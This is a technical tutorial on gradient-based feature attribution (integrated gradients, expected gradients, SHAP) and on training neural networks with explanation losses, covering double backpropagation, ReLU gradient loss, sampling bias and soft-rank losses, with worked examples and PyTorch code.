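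Averaging over baselines preserves this agreement, so for a model of this kind, expected gradients equal the marginal SHAP values even if the features are correlated. Independence matters only for conditional SHAP values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that these equal the marginal ones when the features are independent. In the earlier example with two background rows, setting $c = 0$ gives expected gradients of $a/2$ and 0, which match the marginal SHAP values but not the conditional ones.

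Sarpong and Commey describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but in general that is true only for this class of models. According to the SHAP package's documentation, averaging over baselines makes integrated gradients approximate SHAP values. Averaging removes the dependence on a single baseline, but all the features still change together. For other models, more draws bring the estimate closer to the exact expected gradients, not to the SHAP values.

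### Where they differ

The small model breaks the condition because $x_2$ is squared in a term that also contains $x_1$. For a term $x_1^p x_2^q$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the credit in the ratio $p$ to $q$, while SHAP always divides it equally. In $x_1x_2^9$, for example, $x_2$ gets 90 percent with integrated gradients and 50 percent with SHAP.

This can change the ranking of the features. In the small model, the SHAP value of $x_1$ exceeds that of $x_2$ by $a$, but the difference in integrated gradients is $a - c/3$. Suppose $c$ is positive. If $a = 0$, the SHAP values are tied, but integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ first. If $a$ is between 0 and $c/3$, the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, so a penalty on rankings could push the model in opposite directions depending on which method it used.

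For two features, Sun and Sundararajan's proof leads to an exact formula for the gap. Draw a rectangle with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. The diagonal cuts it into a triangle $T_1$, where $x_2$ has moved further towards its input value than $x_1$ has, and a triangle $T_2$, where $x_1$ has moved further. If both features are higher at the input than at the baseline, then

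$$\phi_2 - \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac12\left(\iint_{T_2}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1dx_2 - \iint_{T_1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1dx_2\right).$$

The mixed derivative measures how strongly the two features interact at each point. If it is the same everywhere, its integrals over $T_1$ and $T_2$ cancel and the methods agree. In the small model, this derivative is $2c\,x_2$, which is larger on average in $T_1$. It integrates to $2c/3$ over $T_1$ and $c/3$ over $T_2$, so the SHAP value of $x_2$ is $c/6$ lower than its integrated gradient.

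Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on two other functions, with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0):

| Function | Integrated gradients (x₁, x₂) | SHAP (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 180, 36 | 170, 46 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The SHAP values given for the minimum, 2.5 and −1.5, are wrong. The minimum is 0 when either feature is at its baseline, so neither feature adds anything on its own, and each gets half of the total change of 1, which is 0.5.

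A neural network with one ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can calculate the minimum of two features as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller feature. If $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the attribution of $x_1$ drops from 0.99 to 0, while its SHAP value only rises from 0.495 to 0.5. Averaging over varied baselines smooths out this drop.

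Neither answer is obviously wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi find it reasonable to treat the smaller feature as the critical one. They also point out that integrated gradients has an advantage for images with a black baseline, because it runs the model on dimmer copies of the image, while SHAP uses less realistic mixtures of original and black pixels.

### How close the values are in practice

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on 18 metrics from the SHAP package, using synthetic data with correlated features. Each metric keeps or removes the features with the most positive, most negative or largest attributions, and replaces the missing values with average, resampled or imputed ones. Expected gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 metrics, but often only slightly. For example, when the test kept the most positive features and replaced the rest with averages,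 expected gradients scored 3.731 and integrated gradients scored 3.667. The reported p-value of 0.00007 overstates the evidence because it treats the 18 metrics as independent, though they share the same data. The comparison included only two other methods, plain gradients and random attributions. The test measured how well the methods found important features, so it doesn't show how close expected gradients are to SHAP values.

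Ancona and colleagues measured that distance directly, though for integrated gradients with a zero baseline rather than expected gradients. One of their networks predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from only 18 features, so they could calculate exact SHAP values from 262,144 model outputs per example. For a DNA classifier and a digit classifier, they estimated the SHAP values by sampling feature subsets until the estimates converged. They also proposed a method that passes a probability distribution over random feature subsets through the network. It came closer to the SHAP values than integrated gradients and the other backpropagation methods, which they call "fast but coarse" approximators.

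Recent comparisons don't settle how accurately GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values for neural networks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) applied GradientSHAP and four other explanation methods to 11 image models. It scored the attributions by their overlap with regions that annotators had marked, which measures plausibility rather than closeness to SHAP values.

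*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk et al., July 2026) compares GradientSHAP with KernelSHAP, but for explaining an optimiser rather than a neural network. The optimiser recommends settings for a machine that crushes ore between two rollers. It chooses the pressure and roller speed $p^*$ that minimise a loss $L(p, s)$, where $s$ holds 22 features describing the ore and the production targets. The aim is to explain why the recommended settings changed between two operating points.

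GradientSHAP needs the slope of $p^*$ in each feature, but the optimiser finds $p^*$ by a search, not with a formula that one could differentiate directly. Darm and colleagues get the slope by implicit differentiation. At the optimum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $p$ is zero. It must stay zero when $s$ changes slightly and $p^*$ moves in response, which gives

$$\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial s} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial p^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial p\,\partial s}.$$

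Each explanation compares the new operating point with a single earlier one, so the method is really integrated gradients. Across 72 pairs of operating points, its values correlated above 0.99 with KernelSHAP's for each single-number feature except the product target. The two methods also gave nearly identical average profiles for the 20 particle-size features.

Darm and colleagues report that their method is more than 40 times faster than KernelSHAP. It took 8 seconds with 3 points along the line, while KernelSHAP took 363 seconds with 1,000 samples. But they also found that KernelSHAP was already stable with about 100 samples, which took 38 seconds. Their method is a little under 5 times faster than that.

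The two methods may agree closely largely because the changes being explained are small. In the example, whose figures were altered for confidentiality, the recommended pressure falls from 125 to 122 bar. The optimiser's response is probably almost linear over such a short distance, and the two methods agree exactly for linear functions. A neural network's output is likely to curve much more between an input and a randomly chosen training example.

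## How is an explanation loss backpropagated in practice?

Training with expected gradients adds a second backward pass to every step. The first finds the slopes that make up the attributions. The second finds how a loss built from those attributions would change with each parameter. In PyTorch, a training loop with one draw per example looks roughly like this:

```python
for x, y in training_batches:
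    b = random_rows)         # one baseline per example
    alpha = torch.rand(len(x), 1)               # one point on each line
    z = (b + alpha * (x - b)).requires_grad_()  # blended inputs
    out = chosen_output(model(z), y).sum()      # forward pass
    slope, = torch.autograd.grad(out, z, create_graph=True)
    phi = (x - b) * slope                       # attributions
    loss = task_loss(model(x), y) + lam * omega(phi)
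    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()                             # on to the parameters
    optimizer.step()
```

The function chosen_output picks one number per example, such as the score of the correct class. Summing these numbers lets a single call return the slopes for every example in the batch, since each example's output depends only on its own input. Batch normalisation in training mode breaks that assumption because it makes each output depend on the other examples in the batch.

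The small model $f(x) = a\,x_1 + c\,x_1x_2^2$ can again serve as an example, with $a = 0$, $c = 1$, input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) and the penalty $\Omega = \phi_1^2$. If the draw is $\alpha = 0.5$, the blended input is (0.5, 0.5), and the slope in $x_1$ is $a + c\alpha^2 = 0.25$, which is also the estimated attribution. The penalty is therefore 0.0625. Its derivative with respect to the attribution is 0.5, and the attribution's derivatives with respect to $a$ and $c$ are 1 and 0.25, so the parameter gradient is (0.5, 0.125). If the correct answer is 1, which the model already outputs, a squared-error task loss adds nothing to this first step. A step of size 0.1 then gives $a = -0.05$ and $c = 0.9875$, and the exact attribution $a + c/3$ falls from 0.333 to 0.279.

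### The second backward pass

The attribution already contains a derivative in the input, so its parameter gradient contains a mixed second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \hat\phi_i}{\partial \theta} = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta\,\partial x_i}(z)$$

The hat marks an estimate from random draws. A full table of these derivatives would have one entry for each feature-parameter pair, or a billion entries for 1,000 features and a million parameters. Double backpropagation avoids building the table. It first calculates the weight $v_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\partial\Omega/\partial\hat\phi_i$ for each feature. It then holds these weights fixed and differentiates the single number $\sum_i v_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ with respect to all the parameters at once.

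*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes the forward pass and first backward pass as one network of twice the original depth. Backpropagation then runs through this whole network, so the computer has to keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory until the end of the step.

Etmann also counts the linear operations that carry signals between layers, excluding those that form the weight gradients. An ordinary training step in a network of $L$ layers takes $2L - 1$ of these operations. Penalizing the input gradient of a chosen output raises this to $5L - 2$, or from 19 to 48 for ten layers. Expected gradients evaluates the slope at the blended input, so it cannot share the task loss's forward pass. By the same count, it takes $6L - 2$ operations with one draw, or 58 for ten layers, and each further draw adds $4L - 1$. With ten draws, the ten-layer network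 needs 409 operations per step, more than 21 times the ordinary number.

Measured times for a single gradient are in a similar range. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) penalised the input gradient of the task loss in a large image model, and a batch took 1.85 seconds, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. Erion and colleagues found that training the image network VGG-16 using expected gradients with one draw took nearly the same time and memory as using a plain input-gradient penalty. By contrast, they cite Liu and Avci's finding that training with integrated gradients could take up to 30 times as long as standard training.

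Memory also grows with the number of draws, because the derivative of a non-linear $\Omega$ depends on the average of all of them. One way to avoid this is to compute the average first without storing a graph, compute the weights $v_i$, and then repeat the same draws one at a time, backpropagating from each before starting the next. This needs memory for only one draw but repeats the forward and first backward passes.

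### What ReLU networks leave out

A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative and on otherwise, so for any given input the whole network acts as a linear function. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices of two hidden layers and $w$ holds the output weights, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2\, w$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are masks, diagonal matrices with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each unit that is off.

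*Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that the second derivatives of such a network with respect to its inputs are zero. Double backpropagation can still work because the explanation loss needs the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the parameters, and the weights appear in the product that forms the input gradient. Etmann shows that the input gradient is an affine function of each layer's weights as long as the masks stay fixed.

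The hidden biases don't appear in the product, so they affect the input gradient only by switching units on or off. The derivative of a switch is zero almost everywhere, so an explanation loss that uses a linear output, such as a class score before the softmax, gives the hidden biases no gradient. The weights also switch units on or off, and backpropagation misses that part of their effect too.

Even in a network with a single hidden unit, backpropagating through sampled attributions can lose much of the gradient. Let $f(x) = \max(0, wx + h)$, with $w = 1$, bias $h = -0.5$, input 1 and baseline 0. By completeness, the exact attribution is $f(1) - f(0) = w + h = 0.5$, so its derivative is 1 in both $w$ and $h$. Each random draw of $\alpha$ gives a slope of $w$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. The average slope is 0.5, which matches the exact attribution. But the derivative of the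 sampled slope is always zero in $h$ and averages only 0.5 in $w$. More draws don't fix this error, because differentiating each draw separately treats the ReLU's on/off mask as fixed.

Softplus is a smooth replacement for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta u}\bigr)$$

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, note that its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$ and that it approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With softplus, moving the bias changes the slope gradually, so backpropagation can follow the change. For the single unit, this restores the missing derivatives:

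| Activation | Derivative of the exact attribution (w, h) | Average from double backpropagation (w, h) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.993, 0.987 | 0.993, 0.987 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the network close to its ReLU version but makes the estimates noisier, because only the few draws that land near the bend contribute to the derivative with respect to the bias. In the example, a one-draw estimate of that derivative has a standard deviation of about 0.8 with $\beta = 10$ and 4.0 with $\beta = 100$.

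Etmann is less worried about ReLU. The loss jumps when a unit switches, but averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps, as Etmann demonstrates with a small network trained to fit a sine curve. However, smoothing doesn't fix the gradient in the single-unit example, where the average attribution changes smoothly with the bias but backpropagation still gives a gradient of zero.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the activation directly. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, an image classifier with ReLU units, and made copies with the smooth activations GeLU and SiLU. They trained each version with the same penalty on the size of its input gradients, and also with adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under attack.

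| Training | Activation | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.3 | 32.6 |

The ReLU network did well with adversarial training, so the problem was specific to the gradient penalty. That penalty was strong and covered every pixel, so weaker or narrower explanation losses may cause fewer problems. In Erion and colleagues' sparsity experiments, their penalty did make ReLU networks sparser.

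An explanation loss needs second derivatives at every training step, so ReLU has to be replaced before training with that loss begins. *Explaining Explanations* needs them only to analyse a finished model, so it replaces ReLU with softplus after training, without retraining. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries the replacement both before and after training, to make attributions more stable. A pretrained network may need fine-tuning after the switch. Replacing ReLU with GeLU or SiLU cut the ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had to fine-tune it for three epochs (passes through the training data) before the experiment. A softplus with a large $\beta$ should cause less disruption because it stays closer to ReLU.

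A developer can measure how much of the gradient is lost because of the masks. By completeness, the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines, so the sum and this difference should have the same parameter gradient. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient of the difference correctly. If the gradient of the summed attributions, averaged over many draws, is clearly different, double backpropagation is missing part of the effect. In the single-unit example, ordinary backpropagation gives (1, 1) and double backpropagation gives (0.5, 0).

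### One draw per example

Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients stabilized after 100 to 200 draws, but they argue that training needs only one draw per example because the noise averages out. One epoch includes tens of thousands of draws, and every training example can serve as a baseline.

They also avoid loading separate baselines by shifting the batch by one position, so that each example's baseline is another example from the same batch. For $k$ draws, they shift it $k$ times, which works as long as $k$ is smaller than the batch size. In the code above, replacing the line that draws `b` with `b = x.roll(1, dims=0)` does this for one draw. This method uses the training data as the background data, so it is unsuitable if the comparison should be with a particular group, such as healthy patients.

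The averaging argument holds fully if $\Omega$ is linear in the attributions. Most explanation losses are not, and then averaging over examples removes the noise in the gradient but leaves a bias. The reason is that the program applies $\Omega$ to each noisy attribution before it averages. For a squared penalty and an average of $k$ independent draws,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi^2\bigr] = \phi^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi^{(1)})}{k}$$

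where $\hat\phi^{(1)}$ is the estimate from a single draw.

The small model allows an exact calculation. With $a = 0$ and $c = 1$, one draw estimates the attribution of $x_1$ as $\alpha^2$. Its average is 1/3, so the penalty should be 1/9. But the average of $\alpha^4$ is 1/5, which is 80 percent too high. With $k$ draws, the expected penalty is

$$\frac19 + \frac{4}{45k}.$$

The bias also changes which model has the lowest penalty. For general $a$ and $c$, the expected penalty is $(a + c/3)^2 + 4c^2/(45k)$. The second term penalises $c$ even when the attribution is zero. Suppose the task loss requires $a + c = 2$. The exact penalty is then lowest where the attribution of $x_1$ is zero, but the sampled one is lowest where the attribution is $2/(5k+1)$:

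| Penalty | Expected value at a = 0, c = 1 | Attribution of x₁ at the lowest penalty, if a + c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Square of 1 draw | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Square of the average of 2 draws | 0.156 | 0.182 |
| Square of the average of 10 draws | 0.120 | 0.039 |
| Product of 2 independent draws | 0.111 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.111 | 0 |

The fourth row removes the bias by multiplying two separate estimates instead of squaring one. If $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\phi'$ use independent baselines and independent values of $\alpha$, then

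$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi\,\hat\phi'\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi\bigr]\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi'\bigr] = \phi^2.$$

The parameter gradient also has no sampling bias if the activations are smooth. It equals $\hat\phi'\,\nabla_\theta\hat\phi + \hat\phi\,\nabla_\theta\hat\phi'$, which averages to $2\phi\,\nabla_\theta\phi$. With more than two draws, one can average the products of all pairs of different draws. Individual products may be negative, so the printed penalty can be negative even though its expected value can't.

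The bias is not always harmful. At the exact minimum in the table, $a = -1$ and $c = 3$, so the slope in $x_1$ rises from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the input, and the negative and positive parts cancel. The extra term discourages this cancellation by penalising slopes that vary along the line. In a linear model with baselines drawn from the training data, using one draw doubles the average squared penalty, so halving $\lambda$ has the same effect as removing the bias.

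### Penalties that are not squares

The product trick extends to other polynomials, such as a cube, which needs three independent draws. It doesn't work for absolute values, entropy or correlations. Erion and colleagues' smoothness penalty, for example, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions. Even if two neighbouring attributions are equal, their noisy estimates usually differ, so the expected penalty is positive.

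Optimisation researchers study this problem under the name conditional stochastic optimisation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, consider objectives of the form

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[f_\xi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\eta\mid\xi}\,[\,g_\eta(\theta,\xi)\,]\bigr)\Bigr].$$

For an explanation loss calculated separately for each example, $\xi$ is the example, $\eta$ is the pair of random baseline and $\alpha$, $g$ is the attribution from one draw, and $f$ is $\Omega$. If the slope of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $S$, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of one draw, the bias with $m$ draws is at most $S\sigma^2/(2m)$. For the squared attribution in the small model, $S = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 4/45$, so the bound is $4/(45m)$, which equals the bias above.

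For a penalty with a sharp corner, such as an absolute value, their bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws, compared with twice as many for a smooth penalty. Smoothing the corner, for example by replacing $|u|$ with $\sqrt{u^2 + \varepsilon}$, restores the faster rate, but a very small $\varepsilon$ makes $S$ large.

Hu and colleagues accept some bias and control it through the number of draws. One of their schedules increases this number as training proceeds. *Convergence Rate of a Functional Learning Method for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2026) lists this approach among the main ones and also points to work on when unbiased gradients are possible. *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses extrapolation instead. A simple version doubles the penalty calculated from the average of $2k$ draws and subtracts the average of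 the two penalties from its halves. In the small model this gives

$$2\left(\frac19 + \frac{4}{90k}\right) - \left(\frac19 + \frac{4}{45k}\right) = \frac19.$$

For a smooth penalty that isn't a square, the same combination removes the largest part of the bias but not all of it.

The available experiments suggest that the number of draws matters little for accuracy. *VisFIS* used expected gradients to train models to match human explanations, with different amounts of computation. Accuracy was 71.80 percent with 2 extra passes through the network, enough for one draw, 71.75 percent with 15 passes, and 71.54 percent with 30. These runs used a single fixed baseline, so only $\alpha$ added noise. The results also measure accuracy, and a biased penalty could change the attributions without affecting it.

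### Choosing the output and its scale

A classifier's raw score for a class is its logit, and a softmax turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities. *VisFIS* uses logits for its attributions because they are numerically more stable. With two classes, the slope of a probability $p$ is the slope of the difference between the logits multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so a penalty on plain input gradients of a probability can shrink just because the model becomes more confident. Expected gradients are less affected because they add up to the whole change in probability between the baseline and the input. But most of that change may happen along a short stretch of the line between them, which makes estimates from single draws noisier.

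When the explanation penalty is computed on logits, training can lower it without changing any prediction. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's attributions but not the probabilities. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before computing attributions prevents this.

Training a classifier this way also requires choosing which class's output to attribute. The suinleelab repository, which holds Erion and colleagues' code, recommends the correct class, while *VisFIS* tried both the correct and the predicted class. The two choices differ only on examples the model misclassifies.

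Halving all the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged but halves every attribution, so it divides a squared penalty by four. To stop the model from lowering the penalty this way, Erion and colleagues divide each image's attributions by their standard deviation before measuring smoothness. *VisFIS* scales each explanation to unit length before penalising the features that people marked as unimportant. The penalty then depends only on relative attributions. The division is another non-linear operation on noisy estimates, so it adds sampling bias. It also needs a small constant in the denominator in case all the attributions are close to zero.

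Erion and colleagues also turn off dropout when computing attributions. Dropout disables random units during training, so leaving it on would give attributions for a randomly thinned network and add more noise.

### Setting the weight

The right $\lambda$ depends on the model as well as the penalty. For the loss that aligns attributions with human explanations, *VisFIS* chose a weight of 1 for one network and $10^{-6}$ for another on the same dataset. Erion and colleagues tried 20 values between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-1}$ for an image classifier. They kept the one with the smoothest attributions among those whose test accuracy was within 10 percent of the original model's. This gave 0.001, and a stricter limit of 1 percent gave 0.0001. Choosing $\lambda$ by test accuracy makes the reported accuracy slightly optimistic, which a separate validation set would avoid.

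For a network that predicts how patients respond to cancer drugs, they instead chose a weight that made the penalty about as large as the task loss at the start. They first trained the network without the penalty, then alternated between the two losses for five more epochs.

Alternating between prediction and explanation steps can change the effect of the weight $\lambda$. The older TensorFlow instructions in the suinleelab repository use a separate Adam optimiser to minimise the explanation loss. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying that loss by 10 or 100 barely changes the steps. The loss's strength depends instead on the learning rate and the number of explanation steps. When both losses are added together, as in the PyTorch version, $\lambda$ controls their relative strength as intended.

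A strong penalty can also destabilise early training, when input gradients change quickly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed even with smooth activations unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and started with a learning rate of about 0.00001.

### Stopping part of the gradient

Some attributions are differences between model outputs, so training can shrink them by changing either output. For example, the leave-one-out attribution is the output on the full input minus the output with one feature replaced. Penalizing this difference may lower the first output, which is the model's actual prediction.

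To leave that prediction mainly to the task loss, *VisFIS* applies a stop-gradient to the output on the full input and to the output with every feature replaced. A stop-gradient treats a value as a constant during backpropagation. PyTorch implements it as the `detach` method.

The cost is that the update no longer follows the true gradient of the explanation loss. In the small model, the exact SHAP value of $x_1$ is

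$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\bigr] = a + \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

If $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,0)$ are treated as constants, gradients can flow only through $f(1,0) = a$ and $f(0,1) = 0$, and the parameter gradient changes from (1, 1/2) to (1/2, 0). The penalty can still reduce $a$, but it no longer affects the interaction term $c$. For leave-one-out, the attribution of $x_1$ is $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = a + c$. With a stop-gradient on $f(1,1)$, the penalty has no effect on either parameter.

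*VisFIS* lists expected gradients among the methods that receive this treatment. But the sampled formula for expected gradients contains only the model's slope at a blended input, not those two outputs, so detaching that slope would leave the explanation loss with no gradient.

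## How can rankings and signs become training losses?

The explanation losses described so far depend on the size of the attributions, but people who read explanations often look at their order and direction instead. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 of 25 data scientists said they rely most on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen looked at whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at comparisons between particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. All but one thought raw values from different explainers are not directly comparable. For example, LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP values add up to a change in the output.

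A developer may want two explainers to agree on the order of features and the direction of their effects, or want a model to rank features as an expert would. Both require a loss built from ranks and signs. Ranks and signs have no useful derivatives, so training needs smooth substitutes for them.

### Six measures of agreement

Consider two explanations of the same loan decision:

| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B |
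|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Credit history | −0.28 | 0.25 |
| Job | 0.05 | −0.10 |

A feature's rank is its position when we order the features by magnitude, ignoring the sign, with 1 for the largest. The ranks are (1, 2, 3) in A and (2, 1, 3) in B. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* defines six metrics for comparing explanations. Four use only the top *k* features of each explanation, and here we set *k* to 2. The other two use any set of features the user chooses, and here we choose all three.

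| Metric | What it measures | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that the explanations have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k in common and at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k in common and with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k in common, at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks | 0.5 |
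| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

Rank agreement is very strict. Suppose two explanations order ten features identically, except that the last feature in one is the first in the other. Every feature then has a different rank, so rank agreement is 0. Rank correlation is still 0.45, and pairwise rank agreement is 0.8 because only 9 of the 45 pairs have changed order. In the paper's results for a text classifier, with *k* set to 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers, although feature agreement between two of the gradient methods was 0.61.

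Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement are better starting points for a loss than exact rank agreement, because they improve as features move closer to the right order. Exact rank agreement improves only when a feature reaches its correct position. The choice of metric also matters for evaluation, as Müller and colleagues concluded after comparing models by feature disagreement, sign disagreement and Euclidean distance.

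### Why hard ranks and signs give no gradient

Suppose we gradually raise the magnitude of credit history's attribution in explanation A from zero and leave the other two attributions alone. Its rank is 3 until the magnitude reaches 0.05, then 2 until it reaches 0.30, and then 1. The derivative of the rank is therefore zero everywhere except at the two jumps, where it is undefined. Credit history also enters the top two in a single step, at 0.05, and the sign of an attribution jumps at zero. All six metrics depend on the attributions only through step functions like these.

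Having differentiable SHAP values is therefore not enough to train on ranks or signs.

In PyTorch, `argsort` returns integers, which cannot carry a gradient, and `sign` has a derivative of zero everywhere. A loss built from either can fail without raising an error, as can one built from detached attributions.

Noise in the attributions doesn't fix the problem. The average rank over many noisy draws changes smoothly with the parameters, but backpropagation doesn't capture this change, for the same reason that it doesn't capture the switching of ReLU units.

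Sorted values are easier to train on than ranks. In *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) point out that sorting is piecewise linear, so it has a useful derivative almost everywhere. In explanation A, for example, the top two features have 92 percent of the total magnitude, and a loss can raise or lower this share without smoothing because the gradient goes to whichever features are currently in the top two. But such a loss controls only how concentrated the attributions are, not which features come first.

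### Soft ranks

A soft rank is a continuous approximation of a rank. Blondel and colleagues derive theirs by writing ranking as an optimisation problem. Let $m_i$ be the magnitude of feature $i$'s attribution. The ranks are the arrangement $y$ of the numbers 1 to $n$ that minimises $\sum_i y_i m_i$, because the sum is smallest when larger magnitudes are multiplied by smaller numbers. For the magnitudes (0.30, 0.28, 0.05), the arrangement (1, 2, 3) gives 1.01, (2, 1, 3) gives 1.03, and the other four give more.

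We can also search over all the points between these arrangements. With three features, the six arrangements are the corners of a flat hexagon centred on (2, 2, 2). For any number of features, the shape whose corners are the arrangements is called the permutahedron, $\mathcal{P}$. Minimising a linear function over it is a linear program, and the solution is almost always a corner. A small change in the magnitudes either leaves the solution at the same corner or makes it jump to another, so the derivative is still no use for training.

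Adding a quadratic term makes the solution move continuously:

$$r_\varepsilon(m) = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \Bigl(\sum_i y_i m_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i y_i^2\Bigr) = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \frac12\Bigl\|\,y + \frac{m}{\varepsilon}\Bigr\|^2$$

Completing the square gives the second form, in which the soft ranks are the projection of $-m/\varepsilon$ onto the permutahedron. The parameter $\varepsilon$ controls the smoothing, and a larger value pulls the solution towards the centre.

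The permutahedron has $n!$ corners, but the projection doesn't require a search through them. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the calculation for our three magnitudes is:

1. Order the features from the smallest magnitude to the largest and divide by $-\varepsilon$. This gives −0.5 for job, −2.8 for credit history and −3 for income.
2. Subtract the hard ranks 3, 2 and 1, which gives −3.5, −4.8 and −4.
3. Find the closest sequence that never rises. The step from −4.8 to −4 is a rise, so replace both numbers with their average, −4.4.
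4. Subtract the new sequence (−3.5, −4.4, −4.4) from the numbers in step 1. This gives soft ranks of 3 for job, 1.6 for credit history and 1.4 for income.

Step 3 is isotonic regression. Repeatedly averaging neighbouring values solves it exactly in time proportional to $n$. The initial sort takes longer, so the total time grows as $n \log n$. The backward pass takes time proportional to $n$.

The averaging in step 3 also determines the gradient. If $k$ features share an average, raising one feature's magnitude by a small $\delta$ lowers its soft rank by $(1 - 1/k)\,\delta/\varepsilon$ and raises the soft rank of each of the others by $\delta/(k\varepsilon)$. A feature that isn't averaged with any others has a whole-number rank and a derivative of zero.

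| ε | Soft ranks (income, credit history, job) | Derivative of income's soft rank in its own magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91, 1.93, 2.16 | −0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.4, 1.6, 3 | −5 |
| 0.01 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

The small model from the earlier sections has SHAP values of $a + c/2$ for $x_1$ and $c/2$ for $x_2$. With $a = -0.02$ and $c = 0.6$, these are 0.28 and 0.30. If we want $x_1$ to rank first, we can use its soft rank as the loss, which is 1.6 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The derivative of this loss is −5 with respect to the magnitude of $x_1$'s SHAP value and 5 with respect to the magnitude of $x_2$'s. The parameter gradient is −5 for $a$ and 0 for $c$, because $c$ affects both SHAP values equally. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 raises $a$ to 0.03, which changes the SHAP values to 0.33 and 0.30 and puts $x_1$ first. A hard rank would have left both parameters unchanged.

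### Matching the smoothing to the attributions

A suitable $\varepsilon$ depends on the gaps between the magnitudes. Blondel and colleagues prove that the soft ranks equal the hard ranks whenever $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring magnitudes, which is 0.02 in the example. They also give a value above which all the features are certain to share one average. That value is 0.23 in the example, though the features already share one average above 0.16.

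When $\varepsilon$ is between 0.02 and 0.16, income and credit history can swap ranks, but job gets no gradient. If an expert says that job should rank first, a ranking loss with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cannot raise its attribution. The smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough for the features whose ranks should change to receive a gradient.

The same $\varepsilon$ can be too small for one model and too large for another. If all the attributions were ten times smaller, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would give the soft ranks in the first row of the table. If they were ten times larger, the same $\varepsilon$ would give hard ranks and no gradient. The scale of the attributions can change when we switch from logits to probabilities, or when ordinary training makes a classifier more confident. One remedy is to rescale each explanation before ranking, much as Erion and colleagues rescale theirs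 for a smoothness penalty.

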